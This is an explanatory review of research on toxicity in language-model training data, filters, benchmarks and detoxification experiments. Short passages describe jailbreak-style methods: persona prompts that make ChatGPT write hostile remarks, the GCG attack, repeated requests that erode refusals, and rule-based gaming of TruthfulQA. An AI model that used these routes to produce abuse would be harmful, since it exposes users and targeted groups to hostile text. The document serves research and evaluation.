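Filters meant to select high-quality text can keep harmful text at a higher rate than text overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested such filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention named people. A filter trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences and about 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. One trained on pages popular with Reddit users kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Hateful prose can also be fluent enough to pass a filter that scores pages by how predictable they are to a model of good prose. Luccioni and Viviano had earlier found that such a filter removed most of the sexual pages, but their neural network detected slightly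 more hate speech in the best-scoring third than in the sample as a whole.

The choice of toxicity classifier also affects which text is removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared a classifier used for Dolma with one used for The Pile, both open corpora. The Pile's classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged, so two developers could both truthfully say they had removed toxic text even if they had removed largely different sentences. Many developers don't describe their filters at all. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering for harm in those on GPT-4, Claude or DeepSeek-V3, among others.

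### Harmless text that filters remove

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at who is mentioned in the text that filters flag. They took about 100,000 English pages from a 2024 release of Common Crawl and picked out sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. They ran four pretraining filters on these sentences:

- Hatebase, a list of slurs
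- the Shutterstock list of mostly sexual words, which C4's developers used
- the Dolma classifier
- HateBERT, a neural network trained on posts from banned Reddit communities

They also ran three guardrails, models that check requests and replies while a chatbot is in use. These were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out alongside an academic safety benchmark.

At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. In these, the researchers compared mentions of transgender people with mentions of cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth.

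| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | too few to compare |

Four systems flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often. The same four flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, by 11 percentage points for Llama Guard and 12 to 14 for the other three. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

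These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't mean that the Shutterstock list flags half of everything written about cisgender people. The rates also don't account for what the sentences are about. If transgender people appear in pornographic text more often than other people do, a list of sexual words will flag mentions of them more often even when it works as intended. A rate near 96% for a whole region might come from a batch of similar advertisements. The study shows that these filters would remove mentions of some groups at higher rates, but not how much of the difference is error.

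Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as a description of how a wart is examined, which the Dolma classifier had flagged.

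Stranisci and colleagues deliberately filled their small sample with sentences on which the systems disagreed. It therefore contained few clear-cut cases, and the 88.5% can't be taken as the error rate of filters in general. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but because both voted to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. The students also found some material hard to classify. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because they were demeaning, and others for keeping because deleting them would make sex workers less visible.

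The filters also missed some unsafe text. None of them flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two of the guardrails labelled unsafe. Of the 257,210 sentences that passed every filter, each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%. Two thirds of those labelled by Llama Guard concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters targets. But MD-Judge also placed 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and unfair portrayals of groups, which overlaps with what three of the filters target. Since the students overruled the guardrails so often, these counts are better read as upper limits on what the filters missed.

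### From the corpus to the reply

The audits of public web corpora show that they contain harmful text and that some of it remains after filtering. Filters also remove harmless text, which may deprive the model of useful knowledge. The audits do not show that a harmful page caused a harmful reply.

Dodge and colleagues came closest to connecting bias in the training text to bias in a model. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built from a model trained on C4, with 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnic groups. One question was whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. C4 had a similar pattern. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab".

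Dodge and colleagues say that this does not demonstrate a causal link, because UnifiedQA was fine-tuned after training on C4, and the fine-tuning could have introduced or strengthened the bias. They also found that the gap in the corpus varied by source, from 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles to none in Al Jazeera articles. An experiment could therefore train models on text from different sources and compare their bias.

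## Prompting tests for toxic and false text

In a prompting test, researchers give a trained model the opening of a text and score what it writes next. These tests bear on two steps of the argument: whether a base model can produce harmful text, and whether post-training makes such text rarer.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test of this kind, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, and cut each one in half. The first half, about 13 tokens on average, became the prompt, and the models continued it for up to 20 tokens.

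To score the results they used Google's Perspective API, a classifier that several news sites use to moderate comments. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and reported two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts.
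- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 86% |
| CTRL, web label | 0.52 | 49% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 0.49 | 44% | 81% |

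CTRL is a model that takes a label for the kind of source it should imitate. Given only a label, it wrote much less toxic text when imitating Wikipedia than when imitating the general web, but adding a prompt from the web nearly eliminated the difference. The prompt evidently affected the output more than the label did, as one would expect from the mixture-of-writers account.

At least 36% of the "non-toxic" prompts were the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. This complicates the result that drew the most attention, which suggests that a harmless opening leads to abuse about half the time. Gehman and colleagues did not use a sample of ordinary text. They took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic as a whole. Only 21,888 of the prompts were toxic on their own, so at least 28,000 of the 78,112 non-toxic prompts must have come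 from toxic sentences. In many of these cases the human author went on to write something toxic, and a good predictor of human text should often do the same. Some of the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking every word on a list of slurs and swear words lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 47% to 42%. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents lowered it to 22%. The best method, which used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generated text, lowered it to 17%.

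They then scored GPT-2's actual training corpus and found that 4.3% of its roughly 8 million documents were toxic, about twice the share in OpenWebText. OpenAI had left out links from some offensive Reddit communities, but at least 63,000 of the documents had also been linked in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. Of the documents that appear in both corpora and come from news sites rated for reliability, at least 12% came from sites with low or mixed ratings.

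### Why the number of samples matters

Both measures depend heavily on the 25 attempts. If each continuation has a probability p of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of producing toxic text, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts does so is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. With 100 attempts, it is 95%. A model that writes harmless text 97% of the time can therefore have a toxicity probability above one half.

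The formula can also be reversed to estimate how often single outputs are toxic. When GPT-2 wrote with no prompt, 33% of its batches of 25 contained something toxic, which corresponds to about 1.6% of single outputs. For non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's figure of 47% corresponds to 2.5% of single outputs, but only if every prompt carries the same risk. If 47% of the prompts produced toxic text every time and the rest never did, the toxicity probability would still be 47%, but so would the rate for single outputs. The published 47% is therefore consistent with a single-output rate anywhere from 2.5% to 47%.

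The single-output risk is more useful for someone who asks a question once and reads one answer, while the toxicity probability is closer to the risk for a user who keeps regenerating the reply.

### Assigning a persona

An operator can name a character in the system prompt instead of leaving the chatbot to infer one from the opening. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned ChatGPT 90 personas this way, including politicians, journalists, athletes, dictators and plain descriptions such as "a bad person". They used the version available to developers in March 2023. They asked each persona for remarks, usually negative ones, about more than a hundred subjects such as countries, religions and professions. For each request, they sampled five replies and kept the highest Perspective score. They also had each persona continue 2,000 of Gehman and colleagues'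 prompts, once per prompt.

| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Chance of answering a request for something toxic | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

Post-training had made ChatGPT polite by default, but a one-line instruction was enough to make it write hostile text. This is good evidence that post-training had made the behaviour rarer without removing it, at least in that model. Much of the effect came from asking for negative remarks, since toxicity rose much less when ChatGPT continued web text as a dictator. Even when the request was neutral, more than 8% of the personas' replies scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

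Deshpande and colleagues also asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad". Its estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of ChatGPT's replies, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This suggests that ChatGPT drew on a general impression of each character, as the persona accounts predict. That impression may be a caricature, since nobody compared the replies with how these people really spoke.

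Some of the results seem to come more from post-training than from web text. ChatGPT's remarks about Northern Europeans scored an average of 0.29 for toxicity and those about Africans 0.10, although online abuse more often targets minorities. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback used in post-training discouraged hostility towards some groups more than others.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in Chinese with four models and 240 social groups, generating more than 1.4 million texts. They estimated how much each type of persona raised toxicity compared with no persona, on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. Personas of dictators from the first millennium raised it by nearly 0.40 in DeepSeek-V3 but by about 0.135 in Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo. In Tencent's Hunyuan, several personas based on political leaders had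 no clear effect. In Baidu's Ernie 4.5 Turbo, generic personas and male athlete personas raised toxicity by about 0.21 to 0.22.

Liu and colleagues also report that one unpleasant persona made Ernie's output more than 40 times as toxic. The ratio is large mainly because Ernie's score without a persona was close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 would be a 40-fold increase, but the text would still score well below the usual threshold for toxicity.

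The four models also differed in how often they refused to answer. Hunyuan refused nearly half of the requests at first and DeepSeek about 7%. When Liu and colleagues sent the same request ten times, refusals fell in all four models, to just above 30% in Hunyuan. The fall may be due to the counting rule, since their main analysis counts a request as refused only if the model refuses it every time, so each further attempt gives the model another chance to answer. Liu and colleagues read the fall as a sign that safeguards weaken with repetition, but each request was separate and the models had no memory of the earlier ones, so repetition could not have weakened the safeguards. Either way, a persistent user would eventually get an answer to many of the requests.

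### Base models and their chatbot versions

Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version shows more directly what post-training does. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven open models, including two such pairs, on toxic and non-toxic prompts. The "instruct" version in each pair was trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
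|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Post-training cut the rate by about four fifths or more on non-toxic prompts, but by only a fifth to a third on toxic ones. An instruct model that is still likely to continue abuse that someone else started has clearly kept the ability to produce it.

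Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu define the percentages as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right, because the Mistral base model's average on toxic prompts would then be 99.5%, higher than its expected maximum of 0.86. The percentages make more sense as the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output, which is how Gehman and colleagues used the same term. The comparison within each pair should hold either way. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so their rates don't show how often those chatbots produce toxic text.

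### Repeating popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models for false statements with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and superstition. They are designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

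An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. Even so, the best model, GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged truthful answers, answered only 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. If the errors came from the corpus, this would be expected, since a model that predicts human text better also predicts popular errors better. But Lin and colleagues had developed the questions by testing them on GPT-3 and dropping many that it answered correctly, so the errors might instead have come from some quirk of large models. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing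 one to three words. Larger models did better on those versions, so the form of the questions did not explain their worse scores. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Lin and colleagues conclude that imitation explains a substantial part of the errors, though they could not rule out subtler weaknesses.

Larger models no longer do worse. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, tested newer models on a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question. They judged that the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, although nobody had tested people on that version. Among recent base models, larger ones seem to do better. Chatbots still score well above base models of similar general ability, and Evans and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes models substantially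 more truthful. Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger models, but public rankings don't show how well they do on the test. In May 2026 the top entry on one leaderboard was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small open model, with 66.9%.

High scores have also become harder to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that a simple classifier could still identify the true answers with 68.9% accuracy using six facts about each answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negative words. The questions are about myths, so the true answer is often that nothing happens. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers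 and none of the false ones.

Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model, trained on the answers alone, reached 83%. Some of that score may reflect real knowledge, because one can recognise a statement about watermelon seeds as true without reading the question. The model may also have memorised test material, because the questions have been public since 2021 and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that they have ended up in training data.

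Newer models still learn the misconceptions, but they differ from older models in which answer they give. A chatbot that explains why a broken mirror doesn't bring bad luck has learned both the superstition and the correction, and it answers with the correction.

### How reliable the toxicity scores are

Most of the toxicity results depend on the Perspective API. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgement on two samples of 100 texts. They agreed with it on 88% of documents from the web but only 80% of GPT-2's outputs, so it was less reliable on the kind of text they were using it to measure.

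Its errors are also uneven. Gehman and colleagues cite studies showing that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". The same weakness causes corpus filters to delete harmless pages, and in a prompting test it can make a model look hostile just for mentioning a group. Automatic methods also often miss subtle offensiveness, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts* page, so a model that has learned to insult people without swearing could score better than it should.

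Repeated sampling makes a false alarm more likely for each prompt. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, independently of one another. With 25 continuations per prompt, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have at least one flagged for 22% of prompts. Keeping only the highest score therefore selects the classifier's mistakes along with the model's worst outputs. The persona studies have this problem too, because they kept the highest of three or five scores. The Chinese study has another limitation. Google first developed the classifier for English, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss cultural nuances.

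Readers disagree about what is toxic, so a better classifier would not settle every case. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) argue that this disagreement reflects people's identities and experiences and is not just noise. They built a profile for each participant in a large survey of chatbot users, based on the Perspective scores of the replies that person had rated poorly. The profiles varied widely across six kinds of toxicity, including insults, profanity and threats.

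The profiles are weak evidence of how much people differ. They inherit the classifier's errors, and a person who happened to see more toxic replies could get a higher score than someone with identical tastes. Diaconescu and colleagues call the profiles a proxy. Still, their point that people differ in what they find toxic matters when interpreting a toxicity rate. The rate is the share of texts that one classifier scores above one threshold, and some readers would count more texts as toxic while others would count fewer.

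### From test prompts to ordinary conversations

Prompting tests give strong evidence that models can produce toxic text and repeat common errors. ChatGPT's toxicity score rose from 0.11 to 0.62 when it played a bad person, and classifier mistakes can't explain the rise because the subjects and requests stayed the same. It is much harder to estimate how often users see such text, because researchers choose prompts likely to produce it. Lin and colleagues warn that their test could overstate or understate a deployed chatbot's truthfulness because they did not collect the questions from real users.

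The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose the Llama instruct model's rates of 2.6% on non-toxic prompts and 62.8% on toxic ones are accurate. If 1% of users' messages were toxic, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 2.6% + 0.01 × 62.8%, or about 3.2%. If 20% were toxic, it would be 14.6%, with no change to the model. A realistic estimate would need a representative sample of conversations, which companies rarely share with outsiders.

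It is also hard to trace an output to the text that caused it. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-1, which was trained on books, produced toxic text without a prompt sooner than the other models did, and that its corpus was also highly toxic. GPT-3 resembled GPT-2 in both its training text and the toxicity of its output. Both findings fit the idea that models inherit toxicity from their corpora. But GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many weights as GPT-1, and OpenAI trained them on different amounts and kinds of text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the corpus.

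## Training on more or less toxic text

Researchers have tested the effect of toxic text by training copies of the same model on different amounts of it. A base model trained on more toxic text produces more of it. But when the models are post-trained, the one trained on more toxic text can end up less toxic than one trained on hardly any.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known model trained on toxic text is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released in June 2022. It did not come from a controlled experiment. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many users there post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. *Automated Trolling* (2022) puts the dataset at more than 134 million posts.

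The model reproduced the board's style, including its hate speech, trolling and distrust of any information. Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ as if they were people. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. Users were confused at first and recognised a bot mainly because it posted so often. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, eventually blocked access, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

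GPT-4chan shows that a model can learn to write like a hostile forum's users when the last stage of its training contains only text from that forum, but not how a small share of such text in an ordinary corpus affects a model. Kilcher also didn't fine-tune a second copy on the same amount of harmless forum text, so nobody can separate the effect of the hostility from the effect of the forum's style and topics.

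In his model card for *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher reported that the model beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The Gradient pointed out that all three models scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve just by losing some misconceptions and answering more randomly. On the version where models write their own answers, an irrelevant reply counts as truthful.

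A later model, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, showed the opposite effect. It was made by training Qwen 2.5 7B, a stronger open model, on more than 2 million /pol/ threads. Its score fell from 56.3 to 48.5 on TruthfulQA and from 36.3 to 27.8 on one mathematics test.

### Adding 4chan to a cleaner corpus

For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of 4chan text in the pretraining data. They trained models with the OLMo-1B design (about a billion weights) on C4 plus posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the other random parts of training.

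Even the "0%" models were probably trained on some toxic text. Their training data included C4, which Li and colleagues treat as almost free of such text, but Mendu and colleagues count about 2% of its pages as promoting some kind of harm.

Before any post-training, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose from 0% to 20%. They also became better at recognising toxicity. The researchers tested this by asking the models whether statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection about 13 demographic groups, were toxic. Longpre and colleagues (2023) had also found that toxicity filters weaken this ability. General knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%.

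Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic with two methods, a written instruction to be respectful and steering. For steering, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxicity from the internal activity of each attention head (a component that carries information from one part of the text to another). While the model wrote, they shifted the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 from the Perspective API and the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

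| Model and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
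| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At every strength of steering, the model trained on 4chan text (the 10% model) was less toxic than the clean model, but strong steering also damaged it more. A loss of 2.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 7.3% for the correct next token, and a loss of 3.23 to 4.0%. Comparing models with a similar loss is fairer. With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss. With medium steering, its loss was close to that of the strongly steered clean model, and it did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which may be why the advantage is larger on that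 test.

Companies don't usually use steering to turn a base model into a chatbot, so the results for preference training matter more in practice. Li and colleagues used a popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). After this training, the clean model had a toxicity score of 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. After training on example dialogues alone, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8. For both kinds of training, the benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10% to 15% of the pretraining data.

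The researchers also tested whether the models could withstand GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

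### Why a familiar concept may be easier to suppress

Li and colleagues explain their result by how networks store concepts. A network may represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, so that moving along the direction means more of the concept. If it has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap. For each concept i, with a direction vᵢ of length 1, they define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

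entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlapped by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, steering the model 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units, so developers could suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else.

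Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network that had to learn 12 patterns with four dimensions, so the average entanglement couldn't fall below √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. They built a series of datasets in which some patterns went from rare to more common, and trained ten networks on each. These patterns were highly entangled when they were rare, but their entanglement fell towards the average of the others as their share of the data grew. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts.

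The evidence from the larger models is less direct. In the model trained with 25% 4chan data, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate, and more heads had very accurate probes. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect in the model's activity, but the direction for toxicity did not necessarily overlap less with other directions.

The steering results only partly support the explanation that the toxicity direction is less entangled in the 10% model. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models while cutting the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 10% model and only 5 in the clean one, which fits the explanation. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and 0.28 in the clean one, and a less entangled direction should have led to a smaller increase in the 10% model.

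### Taking toxic text out

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) removed toxic text from the training data and tested the resulting models without any post-training. A BabyLM is a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The corpus includes transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but automatic classifiers still flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic.

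The experiment compared a model trained on the full corpus with one trained without the toxic sentences and one trained without an equal number of harmless sentences. The bias test used sets of sentences in which one version fits a stereotype and another contradicts it, and counted how often a model gave the stereotypical version a higher probability. Removing the toxic sentences clearly lowered this bias and slightly reduced the model's language skills. Removing harmless sentences reduced those skills by the same amount without lowering the bias as much, so the smaller corpus can't explain the whole drop in bias.

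This is a good control, and Li and colleagues had no equivalent. But the experiment measured a preference for stereotypes, which is different from writing insults. The models resemble BERT, which fills in missing words and doesn't write replies, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about toxic output.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) measured toxic output from models with up to about a billion weights, trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. For one set of models, the researchers substituted clean text for every training example that scored above 0.25 on a toxicity classifier. In the Pythia-1B design, this cut the share of RealToxicityPrompts prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 59% to 36%, so the training text must have caused a good deal of the toxicity. More than a third of the prompts still led to something toxic, even though the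 researchers scored the output with the same classifier, which favored the filter.

### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

The main method in *IF-GUIDE* looks for the text that makes a model toxic, whether or not the text looks toxic. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted slightly more. For a training example x and a toxic continuation c of a prompt, the influence is:

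influence = −∇log p(c | prompt)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(x)

Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights and corrects for how the weights interact. A large positive value means counting x more heavily in training would make the toxic continuation more likely.

Deleting the most influential examples did not work well. When Coalson and colleagues removed up to 10% of the data this way, toxicity fell by at most 10%. Removing half reduced toxicity by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Many examples had high influence scores because of common words and punctuation.

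The researchers therefore changed the procedure:

1. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones, to cancel the effect of common words.
2. They scored individual tokens instead of whole documents.
3. They ranked documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contained and how high the scores were. Working down the list, they flagged those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
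4. They kept the flagged tokens in the training data but reversed their effect on the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(unflagged tokens) + λ Σ log p(flagged tokens)

With λ set to 1, training raises the probability of ordinary tokens as usual and lowers the probability of flagged ones. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

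| Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Same, scored for subtle toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Word-list filter | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| Standard, then preference training (DPO) | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| Influence-based penalty | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

The largest reduction in toxicity was about tenfold, from 56.0% to 5.4% in the smallest model. That figure probably overstates the method's effect, because Coalson and colleagues chose their toxic examples with the same classifier that scored the output, and took them from the same benchmark, though not from the same prompts. A different classifier, used to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotypes, showed only a 2.4-fold reduction in Pythia-1B. The penalty also raised perplexity by almost a fifth. Applying it later, while fine-tuning an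 existing model, raised perplexity by at most 6.5%, including in a model with 12 billion weights.

Coalson and colleagues found an internal direction that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they pushed the penalised model backwards along it, toxicity rose until every prompt produced something toxic. The model had evidently learned enough about toxicity to avoid it, and the push reversed that mechanism. This counts against their suggestion that their models never learn toxic concepts.

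### Rewriting toxic text

Deleting a toxic page also deletes any useful information on it. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, propose having a language model rewrite such text instead. Each rewrite should stay as close to the original as possible while passing a given test, such as containing nothing toxic. They report that models trained on rewritten conversation logs learned useful facts from them without producing toxic output. Rewriting a corpus can take up to about a third as much computation as training a model on it, but developers can reuse the rewritten text.

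Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use two models to rewrite hate speech. One is prompted to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. The other is a small model fine-tuned on hate speech, and at each step the program lowers the scores of the tokens that this model favours most. The program produces several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

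Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the rewritten text. The share of ToxiGen prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%. For hostility towards disabled people, which the researchers had left out of the rewritten data, it fell from 40% to 19%. The model's MMLU score dropped by only one point, but its writing became much more repetitive. Thorough rewriting contributed to the drop in toxicity, as a simpler version of the method without the hate-speech model only reduced the share from 54% to 48%.

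These models had already been trained on their original corpora, so the experiment shows only the effect of fine-tuning on rewritten text. It doesn't show what happens when a model is never trained on the toxic version. Some of the improvement may also come from further training on polite text of any kind, since Gehman and colleagues had considerably reduced GPT-2's toxicity by fine-tuning it on ordinary non-toxic documents.

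Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus, discarded the few it couldn't fix, and pretrained a model from scratch on the result. The model's bias fell much less than when they deleted the toxic sentences, though its language skills improved slightly. They suspect that the rewriting brought Llama's own biases into the corpus.

### Why the results are compatible

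Removing toxic text helped in some experiments and adding it helped in another, but the researchers measured the models at different stages. Coalson and colleagues' filter made untreated models less toxic, and Li and colleagues' added 4chan text made untreated models more toxic. Li and colleagues' models trained on 4chan text became less toxic than the clean ones only after the researchers added a written instruction, steering or further training. On ToxiGen prompts, the 4chan text raised the untreated model's toxicity score by 8 points, but weak steering then lowered that model's score by 28 points more than it lowered the clean model's.

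Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes rather than toxic output, and they did not treat their models after removing the toxic sentences, so their result doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' either. A model might need toxic text to recognise an insult and still learn stereotypes from that text.

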